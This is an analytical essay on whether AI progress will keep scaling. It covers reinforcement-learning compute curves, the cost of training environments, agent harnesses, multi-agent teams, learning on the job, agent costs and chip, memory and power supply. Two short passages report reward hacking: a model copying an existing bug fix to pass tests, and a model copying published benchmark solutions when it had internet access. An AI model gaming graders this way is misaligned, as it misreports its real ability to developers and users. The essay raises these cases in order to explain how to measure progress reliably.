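Khatri and colleagues, many of them working at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether RL follows a predictable curve. Their formula gives the pass rate R after compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises with compute. In one comparison, the best recipe had a B of about 2. With that value, the model makes 20% of the possible gain by half of C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid, so a tenfold increase in compute from the midpoint leaves little more to gain.

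The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted performance over the rest. Some choices changed only how fast performance improved, but others changed its ceiling. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling of one older recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, with an error margin of about 0.02. Longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and a larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The recipes that performed best with small compute budgets sometimes did worse than others with large ones.

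A forecaster can draw only limited conclusions from this result. The successful prediction covers only a doubling of compute, far short of the two orders of magnitude that a scaling axis should cover. The formula also holds for a fixed model trained repeatedly on the same set of about 52,000 problems, so the ceiling A may partly reflect that the model had learned all it could from them.

### What 2026 has added

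Two developers have since published curves from large runs that have not yet levelled off. Meta reported in April 2026 that its model Muse Spark's success rate on training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, and that accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes similar gains over many thousands of steps. However, the number of steps is a poor measure of compute, because each step uses more compute as answers grow longer.

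Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether early results can show if gains will continue in a straight line or flatten. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family for 200 steps, fitted both a straight line and Khatri and colleagues' curve, and found the two almost indistinguishable. They then continued to 350 steps, using nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line. A second run, identical except for 5,000 added programming problems, levelled off as the curve predicted, but the first 200 steps had not shown which run would slow. Predictions held up well for mathematics and much less well for programming and planning.

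*Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives a three-phase formula for the reward curve that explains at least 91% of the variation in runs with three models. The formula fits past rewards well, but it may not extrapolate beyond them.

The most useful new result for forecasting is that the returns to RL depend on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chess, where they had enough compute to vary both stages. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied RL on puzzles with known solutions. Models with lower loss after pretraining scored higher after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed the same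 pattern.

A shortage of text that slowed the growth of pretraining would therefore also lower the return on RL, so RL can't drive progress independently when pretraining stalls. Shen and colleagues calculated that the best share of compute for RL rises with the budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. At 28%, RL uses about 0.4 times as much compute as pretraining, whereas xAI's chart suggested that Grok 4 used equal amounts for each. This difference doesn't prove that xAI used too much compute on RL, because the best share was still rising at budgets thousands of times smaller than a frontier run.

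Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches new skills or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. They test this by giving the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. If the original model solves as many problems in 1,024 attempts as the trained one, RL has mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. Cheng and colleagues often found that pattern in mathematics, where single-attempt accuracy rose but the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Results for the chess models were similarly mixed. On hard puzzles, RL brought out good moves to which the model had assigned less than a 5% probability, but it also reinforced some bad ones.

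### What a training task costs and who makes it

If the ceiling depends partly on the problems, a forecast has to account for the supply of problems. For Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2026, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build RL environments. An environment is the software in which a model acts, such as a code repository, a copy of a travel website or a spreadsheet program. A task adds an instruction, such as "fix this bug", and a grader, such as a set of tests that the repaired code must pass.

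| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | up to about $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

Specialised start-ups build many of the training tasks. Older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor, whose main advantage is a large pool of workers, also build many. AI developers do too, which lets them avoid paying a supplier's margin and keep their training priorities secret. Some software companies work with AI developers on tasks involving their own products.

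These prices are lower than the cost of the compute used to train on the tasks. One supplier, Mechanize, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task during training. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, and training on them would take $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute. A faulty task bought for $200 can waste $2,400 of compute, twelve times its price.

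The supply of training tasks is evidently limited by management and quality control rather than by money. The interviewees say that finding experts is fairly easy, but that managing them and checking their work gets hard as their numbers grow. One founder said this is what limits his company's revenue. Many of the interviewees sell environments, so they have an interest in describing good ones as scarce. But if they are right, good tasks could be a binding constraint, because extra money doesn't quickly buy better quality control.

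Tasks also stop being useful, though in a different way from text. A model learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. Interviewees wanted an initial success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested discarding tasks once the rate reaches around 70%. At 2%, a group of 16 attempts has only a 28% chance of containing a success, so the model learns nothing from nearly three-quarters of the groups. With 64 attempts the chance rises to 73%, but this takes four times the compute. As models improve, developers need to replace easy tasks with harder ones, which take longer to write and check.

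### How models exploit graders

RL rewards whatever the grader accepts. Suppose a model asked to fix a bug finds the original programmers' later fix still in the repository, copies it, and passes the tests. Any trick that always works has a positive advantage in every group where some honest attempts fail, so each round of training makes it more common. This is called reward hacking, and one such case has turned up in SWE-bench Verified.

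Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to cheating as the mark of a good task. Achieving that resistance takes many rounds of testing, and cheating remained a top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A rising reward curve can therefore partly reflect growing skill at fooling the grader. Only scores from a separate grader that played no role in training can rule that out.

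### How far the training transfers

Most paid work has no automatic grader, so the value of RL depends heavily on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work. Ord expects the gains to be narrow. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody deliberately chose, while RL covers those for which developers have built tasks.

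The controlled evidence is mixed and partly supports him. Cheng and colleagues trained their Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects, one improved while the other got worse. Transfer to other subjects does happen, but nobody can yet predict it from the training data alone. Khatri and colleagues saw gains on the AIME exam as well as on held-out training problems, but this is transfer within mathematics.

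Developers have responded by making more kinds of work checkable. Barber and Denain report fast growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Where no program can grade the result, a second model can score it against a list of criteria. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026), a talk by a researcher at the environment supplier Prime Intellect, covers model judges, criteria drawn from searches, and training signals from real code changes. These methods increase the supply of tasks, but the model being trained can exploit a model judge, as it can other graders.

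Results on real work still lag behind benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models attempted tasks from the institute's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. The test doesn't isolate the effect of RL, since the models also differ in pretraining and in other ways. But it suggests that a rise in scores on checkable tasks may not mean an equal rise in useful work.

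### The curve a forecaster should ask to see

Most published RL curves leave out at least one thing that a forecast needs. A developer who claims that RL will keep driving progress should be able to show a curve with these features:

- **Stated compute.** The horizontal axis should give FLOP, including those spent on generating attempts, over at least two orders of magnitude. It should also mark the point at which RL compute equals pretraining compute, because further increases become expensive there.
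- **Fixed answer length.** Separate lines for, say, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million tokens per answer would show how much of the gain users must pay for each time.
- **Held-out tasks.** The scores should cover new problems of the kind used in training, problems from other fields, and work that people grade. The number of distinct training tasks belongs next to them.

The developer should also fit the curve to the first tenth of the compute and publish the prediction before finishing the run. Predicting results after a tenfold increase in compute would be a much harder test than predicting them after a doubling, as researchers have managed so far.

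If scores at a fixed answer length kept rising steadily after RL compute matched pretraining compute, RL would count as a separate scaling axis, and Ord's rule would need revising. If scores at each fixed length stayed flat and only longer answers scored better, a forecast should rest on the supply and price of inference compute instead. If scores levelled off but rose again when the developer doubled the number of tasks, the supply of training environments would be the bottleneck, and more chips would not help much until that supply caught up.

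## Judging tool use, teams of agents and learning on the job

Developers can also get more out of a model after training by giving it tools, running many copies together, or letting it keep what it learns from one task to the next. Any of these would count as a new scaling axis only if it brought gains that spending the same compute on longer answers or more independent attempts would not.

### The loop of acting and observing

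An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and chooses an action, such as a web search or a command. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the history, and the model reads the longer history and chooses again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn of the loop like this:

action = π(history), observation = E(action), new history = history + (action, observation)

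Here π is the model's way of choosing and E is the environment, such as a website or a folder of code. The surrounding program, called a harness or scaffold, determines which tools the model has. When the history outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, the harness also determines which parts the model still receives.

Developers can easily increase the number of turns, but every turn uses tokens, so adding turns is a way of using more inference compute. Tools are harder to quantify. A code runner lets a model calculate exactly and test its own work, but a developer can't supply ten times as much of it. Kim and colleagues used six benchmarks, each with a different number of tools, from 2 to 16, so their data can't separate the effect of more tools from the effect of a different kind of task.

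### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

Running one model in several harnesses shows how much of its score comes from the surrounding software. The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out by playing. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number human players take. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, and this table compares them at four of the six levels of reasoning effort.

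| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the harness made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

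Neither harness let Astra run code, so the gap comes from memory rather than tools. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and shortened long conversations by summarising them, which developers call compaction. With better memory, Astra finished sooner and cost less. (In a separate harness that did allow code, it wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver.)

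OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and used a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

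TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. In that harness, switching to Astra added 55 points, and the better harness then added 36 at maximum effort. Changing the harness first instead attributes roughly 25 points to the harness and 60 to the model, but this split is less reliable because GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Astra's scores come from a semi-private set. Either way, the model contributed more than the harness, but a forecaster who credited the whole rise to the model would overstate its progress by more than half.

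### Why a better harness is a one-off improvement

Changing the harness has produced large score differences on other benchmarks too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, and that GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. These comparisons don't show which harness feature matters, because public harnesses differ in many ways at once.

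Stronger models often depend less on the harness. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three harnesses each. Two models' scores varied by less than 2 points, and the third's by 7.5. Scores near the maximum leave little room for differences, but token use still varied. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 1.3 million in another.

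Astra's 36-point gap shows that this narrowing isn't a general rule. A harness can still hold back a strong model by withholding something the model learned to rely on in training, such as its earlier reasoning. Harnesses can also inflate scores. With open internet access, one frontier model copied published solutions on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. After the testers blocked GitHub, it still solved only 237 of those tasks.

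Better harnesses therefore fail the first test for an axis, because nobody can keep scaling them up tenfold. Once a model has its full history and suitable tools, supplying them brings no further gain. A sudden benchmark record may reflect a better harness rather than a better model. The safest way to tell is to test old and new models in the same harnesses, at the same effort and on the same tasks. Even then, the choice of benchmark matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well model rankings agree across harnesses and found values from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

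### One agent against several

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to systems that outperform large organisations. A fair test of a team compares it with the same number of agents working alone. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 30%, that is 76% for four agents and 94% for eight, without any communication between them, provided there is a way to identify a correct answer.

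Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. In one team design, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the other three, the agents reported to an orchestrator, debated with one another, or did both. The table shows the change in average success rate relative to a single agent.

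| Benchmark | Single agent | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

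Teams gained most where the work split into parts that didn't depend on one another. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while a second followed regulatory news and a third studied the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that all the agents could already see, and then used tokens on reporting.

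The researchers also propose that adding agents tends to hurt when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The general pattern is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less to improve, but the exact figure is poorly supported. They calculate it by dividing one regression coefficient by another, and the first is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent's success rate is below the threshold, yet teams with an orchestrator still did 19% worse.

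Their budgets weren't strictly equal either. They matched the maximum number of reasoning rounds, but estimate that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra compute.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled the number of thinking tokens more directly. It compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require combining several facts. With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debating agents averaged 37% and the single agent 29%. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39% and the debaters 38%. At every budget above the lowest, the single agent was the best or statistically tied for best. The control was imperfect for Google's Gemini models, which produced more visible reasoning when a team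 split the same nominal budget over several calls.

### Why errors and coordination costs grow

Tran and Kiela explain their result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything one agent has read and M is a message written from C, then M can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary can omit facts that matter later and can't add any that its writer didn't have, so an ideal single agent with the whole history should do at least as well as one that sees only the summary. Real models use long histories imperfectly, so a team that filters the material well can do as well as a single agent. The theorem also doesn't cover teams whose members collect different facts, which may explain why the results on the financial tasks were so different.

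Communication also gets harder as teams grow. If every agent sends one message to every other, four agents exchange 12 messages and sixteen exchange 240. Suppose each message has a 95% chance of arriving, being read and being recorded correctly. A given agent then has an 86% chance (0.95³) of ending up with everyone's information in a team of four, and a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) in a team of sixteen.

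Kim and colleagues estimate that errors spread 17.2 times as much in teams of separate agents as with one agent, but only 4.4 times as much when an orchestrator checks the results. These figures measure the extra work caused by failures. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as with one agent. The measure of extra work didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for the other measures of coordination.

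*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in software development was lowest with about eight agents. Total token use kept rising as agents joined, so a team of eight isn't necessarily the cheapest.

### Training agents to work together

In most of these experiments, people designed the teams and the models had no training in teamwork. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train teams of four agents without assigned roles. Each agent could choose when to work, send a message or read one. If any agent succeeded, all four received the same reward, reduced by up to a quarter for the tokens the team had used.

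In one task, each agent held a private number and the team had to return all the numbers in order. Trained teams succeeded 93% of the time. When the researchers rewarded each agent only for its own answer, success fell to 13%, because agents learned to wait for the others' numbers and withhold their own. This shows that models can learn to share information, but not that teams do better than separate attempts, since no agent could solve this task alone.

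The other task allows that comparison. Agents searched a maze of 391 rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. Without messages, they tended to take the first door listed and did badly when the exit was behind the third. When they could exchange messages, they divided up the branches, and the overlap between the rooms they searched fell by about half. Six agents trained together scored about seven points higher than six trained alone with the same budget. With four agents, the advantage wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

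Four cooperating agents nearly matched six separate ones, and six cooperating agents nearly matched eight separate ones. Cooperation saved between a quarter and a third of the agents, which is useful but closer to a compute multiplier than to a new axis of progress. Larger teams of separate agents also approached perfect scores, and in the number task every method did poorly at sixteen. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better or worse, and the researchers trained each version only once.

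Developers already run far bigger teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 steps. Moonshot has not published the full method, so the result is hard to reproduce. Teams pass the first test, since developers can multiply the number of agents, but they don't yet pass the second. Kim and colleagues tested at most four agents and Jha and colleagues at most sixteen, and neither study found a steady gain from communication over two orders of magnitude. Until someone does, a forecast should treat most of the benefit of large teams as inference compute, plus a modest saving on tasks that divide well.

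### The case that models need to learn on the job

A new employee may be slow in the first week and valuable after six months. A model that starts each session with the same parameters doesn't improve this way unless something carries its experience over. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to a form of amnesia in which people keep old memories but can't make new ones.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that models' inability to learn on the job is a serious limit. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his own production work. He concluded that companies had been slow to transform their work with these models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of them, not because managers were stuck in their ways. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress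 (Dec 2025)*, he discussed the industry that sells RL environments, arguing that there is little point in training models on each piece of office software beforehand if they will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

The dilemma is less strict than it sounds. Training on common software could be worthwhile even if models later learn the peculiarities of each workplace themselves, and a developer may recover the cost within a year or two. But the gap it rests on is real, because benchmarks start each task afresh and so leave out the experience that builds up in a job.

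David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, reached a related conclusion in 2025. They argued that human data would limit what AI systems can learn, so agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions over long periods. They wanted AI to go beyond what people already know, while Patel is concerned with how useful it is in a particular job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared Patel's view of the problem, while Amodei was more optimistic about a solution.

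### Long context, written memory and changing weights

The simplest way for a model to learn on the job is to reread its experience, with its parameters unchanged. At 40,000 tokens a day, a month of work comes to 1.2 million tokens and three years to 44 million. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths have grown 30-fold a year, which makes context length one of the fastest-growing inputs to AI progress. But very long contexts are still slow and expensive to process, and a model that can accept 44 million tokens won't necessarily draw the right lesson from them.

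Written memory takes fewer resources. The agent keeps notes or summaries and reads them at the start of the next session. Astra's 36-point gain from better memory suggests how much an agent's own notes can leave out, although it concerns memory within a game, not over months of work. Models can also misuse their notes. *When Memories Get Good* reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored. It still predicts that better memory and longer contexts will make learning on the job quite useful during 2026 and 2027, without any theoretical breakthrough.

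A third approach updates the model's weights during use. With TTT-E2E, a method described by NVIDIA, the model keeps training on the text it is reading and stores what it learns in its weights instead of rereading everything. The developers tested models with 3 billion parameters and report that the gains showed no sign of stopping as contexts grew longer. But they measured loss and speed on long texts, which doesn't show whether a model gets better at a job. Updating the weights may also overwrite old skills with new lessons.

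*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field mostly treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. If managing context is enough, no breakthrough is needed, and the limits are the cost of long contexts and how well models use them. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this view for tasks that take hours. Others argue that rereading notes can't replace the deeper understanding people build over years. Results from a game with fixed rules can't settle whether they are right.

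For learning on the job, the input to increase would be retained experience. Agents clearly have room to retain more, but the evidence so far doesn't show that doing so predictably improves their performance at work. A suitable test would give an agent several hundred related tasks from one workplace and compare its success after 1, 10 and 100 of them with that of a control agent that had the same compute but no memory of earlier tasks. If the gap between the two agents kept widening by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in experience, learning on the job should count as an axis. If the gap levelled off after ten tasks, memory would be another one-off improvement.

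### What long tasks cost

Longer histories, more agents and more turns all use tokens, so even a method that works may cost too much. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord divided the cost of an agent's attempt at a task by the time the task takes a person, which gives an hourly rate to compare with wages. His figures come from a METR chart of time horizons against spending.

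| Model | Best hourly rate | Rate on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its progress levels off |
| GPT-5 | about $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on 90-minute tasks |
| Human engineer | $120 | about the same |

Each model's hourly rate rises steeply near the limit of what the model can do. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord calls this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't keep growing. He cautions that the chart covers few models, that he didn't plot the rates against release dates, and that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high.

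The cost per finished task is higher still, because an agent fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon. At $120 an hour, GPT-5's attempt at a two-hour task costs $240, as much as hiring a person. At two attempts per success, each finished task costs $480, and some tasks fail however often the agent tries. Failed attempts can also cost more than successful ones. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median successful run.

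*Agent economics* extends this reasoning to tasks beyond the horizon by assuming that an agent's chance of success halves with each additional fixed stretch of work. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would complete one in 16 eight-hour tasks. Each attempt at the longer task costs four times as much, and each success takes eight times as many attempts, so a finished task costs 32 times as much, while a person's wages only quadruple. In this model, a tenfold price cut extends the longest affordable task by about 6.6 hours, while doubling the horizon doubles the length of that task. The author revised the model after a comment from Ord, but it is still rough, and real failures don't follow such a regular pattern.

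The outlook is less bleak for any fixed level of ability, because its price keeps falling. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that it falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, a range that extends somewhat above Epoch AI's rough figure of 5–10x. Better software can also lower costs, as when the harness that raised Astra's score at maximum effort cut the bill by a third. Ord asked whether the newest and longest tasks are getting cheaper relative to human work, and neither finding shows that they are.

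A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, drawing on an OpenAI post, suggested that the value of the work may grow as fast as its cost. That could hold for a mathematical proof or a security flaw that no employee would have found, but customers won't pay more for ordinary tasks than they would pay a person. A forecast of time horizons is therefore more useful if it includes a price limit, for example by predicting the longest task that agents will complete half the time for less than a person would charge.

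## Measuring the hardware limits: chips, memory, power and money

Longer answers, larger teams of agents and more reinforcement learning require more computing hardware, and supplying and running it depends on several industries working in sequence. Factories etch chips onto silicon wafers, a second process joins each chip to its memory, and data centres supply electricity and cooling. Lenders finance much of this before customers pay. A shortage at one stage can delay the rest, so a forecaster needs to know how fast supply is growing at each stage, how long new capacity takes to build and whether buyers already face shortages.

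### Why published growth rates differ

Analysts often count computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak FLOP per second. Published growth rates for AI hardware range from below 2x to 4.6x a year, and most are compatible with Epoch AI's October 2026 figure of 2.5x for new capacity. The table converts doubling times to yearly rates.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
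|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5x |
| Computing power of AI chips, older estimate | since 2022 | 3.3x |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | 2025 | 3x |
| Computing power of the largest single site | since August 2024 | 3.3x |
| Electrical power of the largest single site | since mid-2024 | 2.3x |
| Capacity of AI chips to run agents | latest year | 4.6x |
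| 8-bit computing power of AI chips | latest year | 2.6x |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI's figure of 3.3x goes back to 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for H100 chips and new capacity grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026, so the data may reflect a lull between chip generations.

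The stock of AI chips also grows at a different rate from annual sales. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. About 13 million of those were sold in 2025, 2.7 times as many as in 2024. If sales grow 2.5x in 2026, they will add another 33 million and bring the total to 53 million, only 2.7 times the 2025 figure. The stock has been growing faster than sales because so few AI chips existed before 2023, and its growth rate will fall towards that of sales. A forecaster who extended the tripling to the end of 2028 would predict 540 million H100-equivalents, while sales growth of 2.5x a year would give about 345 million.

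Growth estimates depend just as much on the unit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the number of chips in leading systems grew 1.6x a year and the performance of each chip also grew 1.6x, so total performance grew about 2.5x. The systems' power needs grew 2.0x a year and their hardware costs 1.9x. Epoch AI estimates that between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power.

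The 4.6x and 2.6x figures also differ because they measure different things. The 2.6x figure counts only arithmetic, while the 4.6x figure uses an index, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, that also includes memory and communication between chips. Memory and communication can both slow text generation, even when the chips have spare arithmetic capacity.

### Logic wafers and packaging

The logic die, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic, is made on a silicon wafer. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that factories worldwide produced 3.2 to 3.5 million of these advanced wafers in the period that supplied 2025's chips. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used only about 12% of them, while phones, personal computers and networking equipment took much of the rest.

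Demand from AI is growing quickly from that small base. The four designers' spending on all chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and logic dies stayed at 13–14% of the cost, so spending on them more than doubled. Turning a wafer into a finished chip takes about 16 weeks, but building a new factory takes years. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives this delay as the reason chip production has become a binding constraint on new AI computing capacity.

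Wafers constrained AI chip production less than the other components did in 2024 and 2025, because AI companies could outbid phone makers for existing capacity. Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, places the logic die and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far denser connections than an ordinary circuit board. Packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip ships. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but outside estimates put it at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Going by the midpoints, capacity grew 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025, or nearly fivefold in two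 years. TSMC can evidently expand packaging faster than a chip maker can build a new wafer factory.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's output. Epoch AI puts their share at over 90% for 2025 as a whole and at 80–85% after the shortage eased. A high share alone doesn't prove a shortage, because few other products need this kind of packaging and AI companies would take most of it even if TSMC had capacity to spare. It does mean that they can't get more by outbidding other industries and have to wait for TSMC to expand. *Too Important to Ignore*, a trade-press summary from I-Connect007, describes packaging as a potential bottleneck through 2028.

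### High-bandwidth memory

The shortage then moved to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. The three companies that make it are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Micron estimates that the market grew 1.9x, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, though some of that growth may come from higher prices. Supply has grown much faster when measured by bandwidth, the rate at which the memory can deliver data. Epoch AI multiplied shipments of each chip model by its bandwidth and got a total of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, growing 4.0x to 4.5x a year. The total includes shipped chips that may not be running yet.

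Newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, though the first figure could be as high as 62% and the second as low as 54% if all component costs lay at the extremes of their ranges. The rise in memory spending is clearer, at about $20 billion of the $30 billion that the four designers added to their component spending in 2025.

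By the second half of 2025 these companies were using nearly all of the world's HBM, partly because new American export controls had cut off Chinese customers. Those customers had bought an estimated $1.4 billion of HBM from Samsung in December 2024 alone. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to fund new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines. These offers are better evidence of a shortage than the companies' share of HBM use, because buyers would have little reason to make them if they expected supply to catch up soon. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027.

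### Data centres and power

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. The record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Computing power has grown faster because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site had the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024. By June 2025 the record was 300,000.

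Individual developers have grown faster than the industry. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also became more efficient, its computing power grew about 4x a year. OpenAI expects to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its data-centre capacity would grow 2.5x a year, somewhat slower than the roughly 3x a year before.

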